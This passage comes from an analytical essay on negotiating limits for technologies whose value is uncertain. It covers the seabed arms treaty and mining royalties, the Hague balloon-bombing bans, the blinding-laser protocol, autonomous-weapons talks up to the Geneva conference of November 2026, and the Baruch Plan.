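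Neither thought the likely winners were unknown. Pardo warned that a few countries could use their technical skill to achieve "near-unbreakable world dominance" through control of the seabed. He also advised against letting the United Nations run the new system, because countries that could already exploit the ocean floor were unlikely to accept a body in which small countries had the same vote as the United States or the Soviet Union.

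### The ban on nuclear weapons

In part of his speech, Pardo described devices on the seabed that could track submarines, ballistic missile defences on undersea mountains, and mobile nuclear missiles near the bottom. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon told American negotiators to seek a ban on weapons of mass destruction on the seabed. According to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, he wanted to "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", as the Antarctic and space treaties had done.

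Both superpowers favoured a ban, but the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* notes that they disagreed about how to verify it. They also disagreed about its scope. The first Soviet draft would have prohibited every military use of the seabed, which the United States would not accept because it already had listening devices there to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty prohibits only nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and facilities built for them, and does not apply within 12 miles of the coast.

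Smaller states doubted that they could detect violations on the ocean floor. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty lets a state check with its own equipment, ask another state for help or go through the United Nations. The General Assembly approved the text by 104 votes to 2 on 7 December 1970, after just over two years of talks. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador all claimed waters out to 200 miles, so they probably worried about what a 12-mile coastal zone implied for those claims. The treaty took effect in May 1972.

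The treaty follows the same pattern as the military clauses of the Outer Space Treaty. It exempted the listening devices that one side was using and the missile submarines that both had. A missile fixed to the seabed offered little advantage over one on a submarine, which could move and was very hard to find. Pardo pointed out that a fixed installation would also need protection against spying and harassment. The terms suggest that neither government gave up much, though records of what naval planners in Washington and Moscow thought of such weapons would be better evidence. The two governments were also in similar positions, since both could have built these weapons, and neither had to compensate the other for forgoing them.

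### From shared principles to divided votes

The General Assembly had begun to discuss seabed minerals in the same years. Its members agreed easily on general aims but split as soon as a resolution touched on who would control mining.

| Date | What states voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1967 | A temporary committee to study the seabed | All | 0 | 0 |
| December 1968 (committee vote) | A study of international machinery to promote mining | 77 | 9 | 18 |
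| December 1969 | A moratorium until states had agreed on rules | 62 | 28 | 28 |
| December 1970 | A declaration of principles | 108 | 0 | 14 |
| April 1982 | The Convention on the Law of the Sea | 130 | 4 | 17 |

The moratorium was the most divisive of the early proposals. It required nothing of countries that could not mine the seabed, and most countries that could, or expected to be able to, opposed it.

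The declaration of 1970 came ten days after the vote on the arms treaty. It called the deep seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind, barred states from claiming any part of it, and said a future treaty would govern mining and share the benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries. The committee responsible for writing the declaration had failed to agree on a text, so its chairman, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, drafted one through private consultations.

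Governments could accept the declaration partly because they interpreted it differently. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, thought it barred mining until the new treaty existed. The United States said mining was a lawful use of the high seas in the meantime. The Outer Space Treaty's promise of benefits for all countries had been just as vague, but governments immediately began negotiating what the seabed declaration required.

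An American proposal from May 1970 does not fit the idea that a leading country will resist equal terms. Nixon suggested that all states give up their claims to seabed resources in waters deeper than 200 metres and accept a system that collected "substantial mineral royalties", mainly to help developing countries. The United States already knew that its companies would be among the first to mine. Nixon's stated reason was that without new rules the oceans might become an area of conflicting claims in which "even the most advantaged states will be losers". The US Navy also wanted to stop coastal states from extending their control over waters that its ships used. The United States was thus offering royalties partly in exchange for order at sea, and it did so with a fairly good idea of its own position. However, the draft treaty that followed in August carried a note that it did not necessarily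 represent the government's final views, which left the government some room to change its terms.

### Who expected to mine

When the UN committee turned to the details in 1971, states divided mainly according to what they expected to do on the seabed or sell from the land:

- Industrial countries such as the United States and Japan wanted their own companies to do the mining. An international body would issue licences under fairly liberal conditions, and the industrial countries would have an effective veto over its decisions.
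- The Group of 77 wanted an International Seabed Authority to run all the mining through its own company, the Enterprise. Each state would have one vote.
- Australia and Canada were industrial countries too, but they exported the same metals from mines on land and wanted protection from the new competition. Developing countries with such mines had the same worry.
- The Soviet bloc had objected in 1968 that an international system would serve Western monopolies. In 1982 it abstained because the final package recognised more early mining sites for Western countries than for its own members.

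These governments could choose their positions by knowing whether they had mining companies with the right technology, mines on land, or neither, even if they didn't know what a nodule was worth. Between 1980 and 1985, only six countries passed laws that would let their own companies work on the deep seabed under mutually recognised licences: the United States, West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and Italy. The situation was much like the island example in which only one state owns ships that can do the mining.

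The number of states slowed the talks. The UN committee grew from 42 members to 90 before a full conference took over in 1973. That conference dealt with the whole law of the sea, including fishing and passage through straits. But the number of states alone cannot explain the trouble over mining, because more than a hundred states had approved the arms treaty without much difficulty.

### Kissinger's two sites

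In April 1976 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed a compromise in which companies and the Enterprise would both mine. A company that wanted to mine would have to propose two sites. The Authority would choose one for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company would get the other.

This works like the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. A company that proposed sites worth 100 and 20 would probably keep the one worth 20, while a company that proposed two sites worth 60 each would keep 60. The company has surveyed the area and knows much more about it than the Authority does, but it does not know which site it will keep. The procedure deliberately creates a small veil of uncertainty after the natural one had gone. It works only if the Authority can tell which site is better.

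The Enterprise needed money and machinery to make use of a good site. In September Kissinger offered to help finance it and to include provisions for transferring technology to it. Many developing countries still thought they had conceded too much, but his proposal became the basis of the two-part system in the final convention.

### The MIT model and payments that depend on results

The conference still had to decide what companies should pay the Authority. In 1978 it gave the question to a negotiating group led by Tommy Koh of Singapore. India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million for each site, and the United States wanted no initial fee.

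Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had meanwhile built a computer model of the costs and revenues of a typical nodule mine. Negotiators could use it to see how a proposed fee would affect a company's return. According to Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981), India's delegate learned that companies would have to pay the proposed $60 million fee five years before a mine earned anything, which would make mining almost impossible. American officials, who had relied mostly on mining companies' figures, learned that a mine could afford some initial fee, and both sides changed their positions.

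Timing explains much of this. A company that needs a return of 15 per cent a year would have to earn about $121 million in the fifth year to make up for paying $60 million at the start. An authority that could earn only 5 per cent on its money would value $77 million in the fifth year as much as $60 million at the start. Any payment between $77 million and $121 million, made in the fifth year when the mine opens, would therefore suit both sides better than the original fee. They can find such a deal only if they work out what a delay is worth to each of them, so ignorance of those values would not help them agree.

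James Sebenius, who had served on the American delegation, studied this case and three others. In *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982), he argues that a model can help negotiators learn, find gains they could share and leave entrenched positions without seeming to give in to an opponent. It can do this only if it appears independent and credible, which was not assured here because the US government had paid for the MIT work. Quaker and Methodist groups helped by holding seminars where delegates could question the researchers.

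The model could not predict the price of nickel in the 1990s, and negotiators still had very different expectations. Sebenius argues that they did not have to settle who was right. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that his 1984 book on the financial terms considers how the parties differed in their probability estimates and their dislike of risk. Such differences can make a deal easier if the payments depend on what happens.

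Suppose a site will earn either 100 or nothing. The company thinks the chance of success is 20 per cent, so it expects 20 on average and will not pay a fixed fee higher than that. Developing countries think the chance is 80 per cent, so they expect 80 and want half, or 40. No fixed fee can satisfy both. But if the company agrees to pay 50 only if the site succeeds, each side thinks it has a good deal because it trusts its own forecast. Developing countries expect to receive 40 on average, while the company expects to pay 10 and keep 10.

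The convention used terms of this kind. A company would pay $500,000 to apply and then at least $1 million a year. Once production began, it could choose to pay either 5 per cent of the market value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent after that, or a smaller percentage plus a share of its net proceeds. That share started at 35 per cent and could reach 70 per cent in later years if the mine was very profitable. A company that feared low profits could choose the second option and pay little if profits were low.

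In Young's theory, states agree on fair terms because they cannot predict how they will do. In the mining negotiations, states could agree even though each thought it could predict this, and better information had removed the proposals that would have stopped mining altogether. Payments tied to profits may also reduce the bluffing that Urpelainen worried about. A company that says it expects to earn almost nothing has little reason to object to giving up a large share of very high profits.

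The method works only if the result can be observed. A company can hide profits, for example by selling its metal cheaply to another firm it owns, so someone has to audit its accounts. The market value of the metal is easier to check but is a poorer measure of profit. Sebenius cautions that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. They did clash over much of the rest of the mining agreement, which concerned who would sit on the Authority's council and whether a majority could change the rules.

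### Why the United States voted no

In 1980 the chairman of the mining committee called the package a breakthrough. Early the next year Ronald Reagan's new administration withdrew from the talks to review the whole draft. It objected to compulsory technology transfer, production limits, the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the council, and amendments that could bind the United States without its consent. It also objected to sharing revenue, so even the payments that Koh's group had negotiated were in doubt.

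The administration also complained that the convention imposed burdensome rules on a vast area "about which little was known" but that might become important. Uncertainty about value was again a reason to refuse, as it had been for the British on Antarctic minerals and for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff on weapons in orbit.

The United States returned in 1982 with 68 pages of amendments. The Group of 77 studied them for two days and refused to use them as a basis for negotiation. A group of mostly smaller Western countries, led by Canada, then offered a compromise that would have met most of Reagan's stated aims, including a guaranteed seat. The leader of the American delegation would not consider it. On 30 April the conference adopted the convention, with the United States voting against. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted no, though mainly for reasons unrelated to mining.

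Metal markets were weak in the early 1980s, so mining looked less profitable to the United States than it had when Nixon made his offer, and no discovery had raised its expected gains. But the government had changed, and the new one took a different view of how much an international body should control. Other likely mining countries had similar prospects but also disagreed. France and Japan voted for the convention, while Britain and West Germany abstained. Being a leader made the terms harder to accept, but it did not by itself decide how a country voted.

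The United States also had an alternative to the convention, because in 1980, before Reagan took office, Congress passed a law that let American companies explore and mine the deep seabed under national licences. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) describe two legal "tracks" that developed, one under the convention and the other under national laws and agreements among the countries that had passed them. The Group of 77 said that such licences had no legal force. Nandan and colleagues write that these laws made the group less willing to accommodate the Americans at the end of the talks. A country that believes it can mine without a treaty gives up less by rejecting one, and other countries have less reason to think that another concession will persuade it to join.

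A 1994 agreement removed most of the terms that industrial countries had rejected. Most of those countries then joined the convention, but the United States still has not.

### The return of mining under American law

The American alternative had little practical effect for decades because nobody mined the deep seabed commercially, but some Americans still wanted to keep it. Groves (2012) argued in a Heritage Foundation report, *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, that joining would only put American companies at the mercy of an unaccountable international body.

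On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 law, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, and the firm reapplied under that procedure.

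The Metals Company had first tried to go through the International Seabed Authority. In June 2021 its partner Nauru, a Pacific island state, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. The Authority missed the deadline. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, reported in February 2026 that the Authority had still not approved any commercial mining contract. In March 2025, shortly before the American order, the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Reis de Carvalho, said that "any unilateral action" would violate international law, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025).

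Higher stakes help explain the timing. Electric car makers want nickel and cobalt for batteries, and Trump's order presented seabed minerals as a way to counter China. The legal position behind the order goes back to the early 1970s.

The international rules, known as the mining code, remain unfinished. TerraDaily reported in March 2025 that more than 2,000 points in the draft were still open. A working group had proposed that companies pay royalties of 3 to 12 per cent of the value of their metals. *Sea of investment* (2026), a working paper on investment law, still calls the Authority's rules for commercial mining underdeveloped.

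Negotiators have turned to computer models again. The International Seabed Authority (2022) describes one that it commissioned from another group at MIT to help its members discuss payments. Models can also mislead negotiators. The marine science blog Southern Fried Science found that a financial model proposed in 2018 had overvalued a mine by about a billion dollars. The model was based on the assumption that all the manganese would go to a specialised market that is far smaller than the market for manganese ore. Mero's profit estimates, made more than fifty years earlier, had a similar weakness.

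Governments also disagree about how much damage mining would do. A growing number say that companies cannot properly assess the effects because scientists have so little data about life on the deep ocean floor. More than thirty governments have called for a ban or a pause. A royalty can rise and fall with the price of nickel, but it is much harder to set a payment for damage that nobody can yet measure and that may be irreversible.

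## Weapons restricted before their value was known: balloons, blinding lasers, autonomous weapons

Governments have also tried to restrict weapons before armies used them widely. In 1899 they banned dropping bombs from balloons for five years, but five large powers declined to renew the ban in 1907. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, and that ban still holds. In 2014 they began to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike, but in November 2026 they could not agree even to negotiate a treaty. All three efforts began early, so timing alone cannot explain why their results differed.

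### Crozier's five years

Russia called the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899, partly because it was struggling to pay for an arms race. The conference agenda included a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons to observe the enemy but had rarely tried to bomb anyone with them. Austria had sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs over Venice in 1849, with little effect. Count Zeppelin's first airship did not fly until 1900.

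The committee dealing with weapons first agreed to a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons. William Crozier, an ordnance officer in the American delegation, then asked it to reconsider. He argued that balloons of the time drifted with the wind and carried very little. Their bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike without affecting the outcome of a battle, so it made sense to forbid them. But a future balloon that a crew could steer might drop its explosives at the decisive point of a battle, which could end the fighting sooner and spare everyone elsewhere. The delegates had no experience of such a weapon and could not know whether it would be useless or humane. Crozier proposed a five-year ban that states could extend if balloons still looked useless, and the conference accepted.

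Crozier thus anticipated Koremenos's case for agreements of limited duration. States could accept a ban on balloon bombing in 1899 because it had little value then, and they kept the ban short because they were unsure how valuable such bombing would become.

Another American delegate, the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, used the same uncertainty about a weapon's value to argue against any ban, rather than for a short one. He opposed banning shells that spread poison gas because nobody had yet developed a practical one, so the delegates would be voting without the facts. The United States joined the declaration on balloons but rejected the one on gas, which had no time limit.

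### Who declined in 1907

The balloon ban had lapsed by the time the second Hague conference met in 1907. The French army had bought a steerable airship, a Zeppelin had stayed in the air for hours, and the Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane. The conference adopted a new declaration that would last until the end of a third peace conference. Britain and the United States signed it, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not, though all five had signed in 1899 and Russia had originally put the ban on the agenda.

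The balloon ban is probably the clearest case so far of governments becoming less willing to agree as the value of what they were restricting became clearer. In Antarctica and on the Moon, later talks ran into trouble although nobody had come much closer to mining. With balloons, governments considered almost the same rule twice within eight years, and the technology became much more promising in between. The conference grew from 26 states to 44, but this does not explain the refusals, since the five large powers that declined had all attended the first one.

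Britain moved in the opposite direction. It was the only great power that had not signed the ban in 1899, but by 1907 it wanted one. France and Germany were by then ahead in airships, which threatened to make the English Channel a much weaker defence. As aircraft grew more valuable, the ban became less attractive to countries that expected to use them and more attractive to Britain, which expected to suffer from them. We would expect this split if countries were learning who would gain from aircraft, whereas a rise in their value alone should have made Britain less willing too.

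The other countries' decisions fit this pattern less well. Russia and Japan did not lead in aviation but still declined to sign, perhaps because each wanted to keep a weapon it might need against a stronger neighbour. The United States, where the Wright brothers had invented the aeroplane, did sign, but its army had turned down an offer from the brothers in 1905 and had no plans for aerial bombing. A country may therefore accept limits on a technology in which it leads if its officials have not yet noticed the lead.

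The powers that refused the ban still accepted some restrictions. The 1907 conference extended a rule against bombarding undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means", a phrase meant to cover aircraft. The rule protected some civilians and left armies free to bomb other targets. As aircraft became useful for bombing, governments moved from banning aerial attacks to regulating them.

The 1907 declaration was due to expire at the end of the third peace conference, which never met because the First World War began, so it has never formally expired. It restrained nobody in that war because it applied only if every country fighting had joined it, and most of the main belligerents had not. An Italian pilot had already dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911.

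Crozier's time limit let governments drop the ban just by not renewing it. But a permanent ban might not have lasted either. The gas declaration had no end date, but Germany still used poison gas on a large scale at Ypres in 1915. The Germans released the gas from cylinders instead of firing it in shells, which let them claim the declaration did not apply.

### Lasers that blind

By the early 1990s armies relied on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A laser can also burn the retina of anyone who looks into it, and several countries had developed devices that could do this, either by design or as a side effect. In 1995 a Chinese state company advertised a portable laser, the ZM-87, that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers two or three kilometres away. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to find and disable enemy sights but could also have blinded the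 person looking through them. Blinding lasers were further developed than bombing from balloons had been in 1899, although no army was widely using lasers to blind people.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held expert meetings on it from 1989. The United States at first opposed new rules. In September 1995 its defence secretary, William Perry, announced that American forces would not use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A month later a protocol against such lasers was adopted by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement to which states add protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser at about the same time.

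The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but states may build and keep them. It also allows incidental blinding, for example when a soldier is looking through a tank sight that a laser is meant to disable. Laser rangefinders, laser-guided bombs, lasers used against optical equipment and weapons that only dazzle people temporarily remain legal. The Cold War treaties were similarly narrow and left related military activity legal.

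Blinding lasers offered armies fairly little. A soldier who can be hit with a laser can usually be shot with a rifle, and dazzling an opponent briefly can achieve much of the same effect as blinding them. The weapons were also small and potentially cheap, so other armies and terrorists could have copied them. Even a country that was ahead in the technology could therefore expect to lose from its spread, particularly the United States, whose forces relied heavily on pilots.

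The moral objection was also strong. The Red Cross argued that blindness would disable soldiers for life, with no prospect of treatment, which went far beyond what an army needed to achieve in battle. Few generals wanted to explain to the public why young returning soldiers had been blinded.

Another protocol to the same convention helps to separate the two explanations. In 1980 states restricted napalm and other incendiary weapons, whose burns also horrify people. But armies had found these weapons useful in several wars, and the protocol mainly limits their use near civilians, without prohibiting their use against soldiers in the open. Moral objection thus led to a ban on blinding lasers but only a partial restriction on incendiary weapons, which were more useful. The objection was still necessary, since governments seldom ban a weapon merely because it has little use.

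A veil of uncertainty adds little to this explanation. China and the United States knew that they had the technology, and both joined the protocol, as did Russia, Britain and France. The ban has no end date and has lasted more than thirty years. It has been easy to keep because it doesn't cover the powerful lasers that armies now build to shoot down drones.

### Positions on autonomous weapons

The CCW held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and a group of government experts took over in 2017. Armed forces already had some of these weapons, though most people then thought of them as a problem for the future. Since 1980 American warships had carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Since the 1990s Israel had been selling the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. The talks began before autonomous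 weapons were widely used, but military leaders could already see what greater autonomy might offer.

Governments' positions have mostly followed from this:

- The United States has long opposed a binding treaty. Its own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without requiring a person to approve each attack. It has also argued that autonomy could make weapons more precise and spare civilians.
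- Russia has said that a treaty would be premature and that existing law on armed conflict is enough.
- China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it did not extend this to developing them. Its definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they are launched, among other conditions.
- India has also called a treaty premature and wants discussion to stay within the CCW, where it has a veto.
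- Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and many others want binding rules. Most now favour banning the weapons that people cannot adequately control, or that target people directly, and regulating the rest.

The American argument about precision resembles Crozier's argument about steerable balloons. Crozier was right that aircraft would become useful, but the bombing of cities in the Second World War showed that he was too hopeful about their effect on civilians.

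China's position involves almost no concession, because the ban would cover only weapons that cannot be called off, and an army has little use for those. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit likewise covered weapons that military planners did not much want.

Supporters of a treaty have meanwhile taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, show how opinion has changed.

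| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the secretary-general | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Completing the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | Moving on to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

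Support held up even though each resolution called for more than the last. Russia voted against all four. India voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024, and China abstained in 2023. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the five opponents in 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

The United States changed its vote after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, much as its policy on the deep seabed had changed under Reagan. But its earlier votes had committed it to little, because those resolutions asked only for reports and discussion. It had also opposed binding rules under Biden.

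Large majorities of this kind are also weak evidence of what the weapons are worth. A country that neither makes autonomous weapons nor expects to fight with them gives up nothing by supporting a ban, and the ban removes a danger. The 1969 vote for a moratorium on seabed mining had the same weakness.

### How far armies already use them

Reports differ on how autonomous the weapons in current wars are. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya might have attacked retreating fighters without a link to an operator. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cites press reports that autonomous weapons have killed civilians in Ukraine. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes the growing deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars.

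NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) is more cautious, describing the drones in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still in control from a distance. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones have struck targets independently in a few cases, but armies have not introduced such drones widely, which seems the safest summary. Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A program that suggests targets to an officer, such as those American and Israeli forces have used in Iran and Gaza, is not an autonomous weapon if the officer really decides. The difference becomes small if the officer has only a few seconds to approve each target.

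War has made autonomy more valuable. A pilot on the ground controls an ordinary drone by radio, and the enemy can jam the signal. If the drone can recognise its target and finish the attack alone, jamming no longer stops it. One operator can also send out many such drones at once. Armies that face jamming every day know these advantages from experience, whereas Crozier had to speculate about those of steerable balloons.

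### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 was a chance to turn twelve years of discussion about autonomous weapons into negotiations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 that would produce a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

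Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Because the convention works by consensus, this blocked formal negotiations for the whole week. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

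The text then became weaker at each stage, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold publishes through Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed and agrees with news reports on the outcome. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night, supporters of a treaty gave up the requirement for a binding protocol and proposed to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30 on Saturday morning.

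The 128 parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will report in 2028. Governments have not decided whether the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a significant achievement, while the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Some countries that had not voted no in New York also resisted. EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey, Stanciuc reports. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Several of these countries could vote for talks in October but still hesitate in November, when the wording might have committed them to something.

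China was more open to a new protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, lists it among the states that supported one or were willing to have one. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had been looking for a compromise. It is hard to know how much weight to give either position, because China and the United States could seem flexible without having to accept any limits as long as Russia was certain to block a treaty. In the same week, American officials said Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of such weapons.

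### Why starting early was not enough

States adopted the blinding laser protocol in 1995 under the same convention and the same consensus rule that many participants blame for the outcome of the Geneva conference. The rule lets any one of the convention's 128 parties stop a decision, and it did determine how the conference ended. But every country with lasers also had a veto in 1995, and none of them thought blinding lasers were worth using it.

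Autonomous weapons have also drawn moral objections. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that letting an algorithm decide whom to kill is "a moral red line". Pope Leo XIV has called for binding rules, and Løvold cites a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, took part in the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure. These objections have not yet produced a ban, so moral concern alone is probably not enough.

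The main difference between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is their expected military value. Blinding lasers had one narrow effect, which armies could mostly achieve in other ways. Autonomy can improve drones, missiles, ships and tanks, and its value grows as computers improve. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. In 2014 armies had not yet used autonomous weapons widely, but the countries best able to build them already expected to want them. Early agreement depends on how useful governments expect a weapon to be, and those expectations can rise long before anyone uses it on a large scale.

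Autonomy is also hard to define. A laser either is or is not designed to blind people, at least in principle, but human control over a weapon comes in degrees. A person might approve every shot, supervise fifty drones at once or only choose the area where the drones search for targets. A rule that required "meaningful" control would leave the threshold unclear, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, and each government could decide that its own weapons met it.

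Checking compliance would be harder still. Two drones with identical hardware can run different software, so that only one needs a person's approval to attack, and an army could switch between the two versions with an update. A hidden ability to fight through jamming could make a great deal of difference, unlike a few hidden bombs in orbit, and a government that gave up this ability could not be sure its rivals had done the same.

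It is less clear that the states with the technology refused because they expected to lead. That explanation fits the United States, as well as France and Germany in 1907, but it does not fit Russia very well, since Russia trails the United States and China in AI. Russia is fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones, and it may have concluded that it needs autonomous weapons even if others have better ones. China is closer to the lead and has been more willing to talk, though partly because it defines autonomous weapons narrowly. Expecting to need a weapon seems to predict refusal better than expecting to lead in it.

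A shorter commitment might have made agreement easier, as it did in 1899, but the United States and Russia wanted guidelines that would not bind them at all. The five-year ban on balloon bombing required armies to forgo something they could not yet do well, whereas a five-year ban on autonomous weapons would apply to current wars. Brazil's delegate said in Geneva that the rules were already late because these weapons are in use.

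Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such a treaty could still make autonomous weapons less acceptable and limit their spread, but its members would give up weapons that the largest armies kept. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had accepted the landmine ban for more than a decade, but all five gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, as they thought they might need mines against Russia.

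## Agreements sought after the stakes were plain: nuclear, naval and ozone

Governments reached agreement in two of three negotiations where they could see what they would be giving up. In 1922 the five leading naval powers agreed to scrap battleships and keep their fleets within fixed ratios, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have since phased out nearly all of them. The two agreements contradict a literal reading of Young's hypothesis that bargaining succeeds *only* behind a veil of uncertainty, because the main parties to both had a good idea of how the terms would affect them.

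### One country with the bomb

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how American policy developed over the next few months. The State Department asked a group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan. The consultants thought inspection alone would not work, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Any such plant run by a country would then be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would have a large head start if the system collapsed.

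Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as American delegate, presented a revised version to the commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once a system of control was working. He also wanted punishment for violators to be certain, and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, with disposal of the bombs first and control afterwards.

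| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The Authority starts work and surveys uranium everywhere, including in the Soviet Union | States ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months |
| Later steps | The United States stops making bombs, gives up those it has and shares its know-how | States consider how to check compliance |
| Punishment | International penalties, with no veto | Each state punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto remains |
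| If the process stopped halfway | The United States would still have bombs and would know much more about Soviet resources | The United States would have no bombs and could not tell whether the Soviet Union was building any |

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the American plan contained a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process after learning Soviet secrets. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both at once. American officials had a similar objection to Gromyko's plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the United States was rapidly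 demobilising its army, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

A State Department plan of December 1945 was more flexible. It would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete, so the two sides might have alternated small steps. But this would have been difficult because the Soviet Union's main asset was secrecy. The United States could have given up its bombs a few at a time, though it had only 13 even at the end of 1947. If the Soviet Union had revealed where its mines and plants were, it could not have taken the information back when the talks broke down.

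Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less. Dean Acheson, the State Department official who had overseen the original plan, pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation at the United Nations would collapse. With or without a veto, the other countries would then have to decide whether to go to war.

The Soviet Union's stated position moved towards the American one. Cables discussed in David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, show that in November 1946 Joseph Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. A scientific adviser had warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. At the end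 of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto stopped it in the Security Council.

### How far the American lead explains the failure

The American lead made it hard to write terms that looked equal. A ban would have required the United States to give up a weapon it already had, and the Soviet Union only one it had yet to build, while delaying disarmament would have preserved the American monopoly. Molotov publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving that monopoly.

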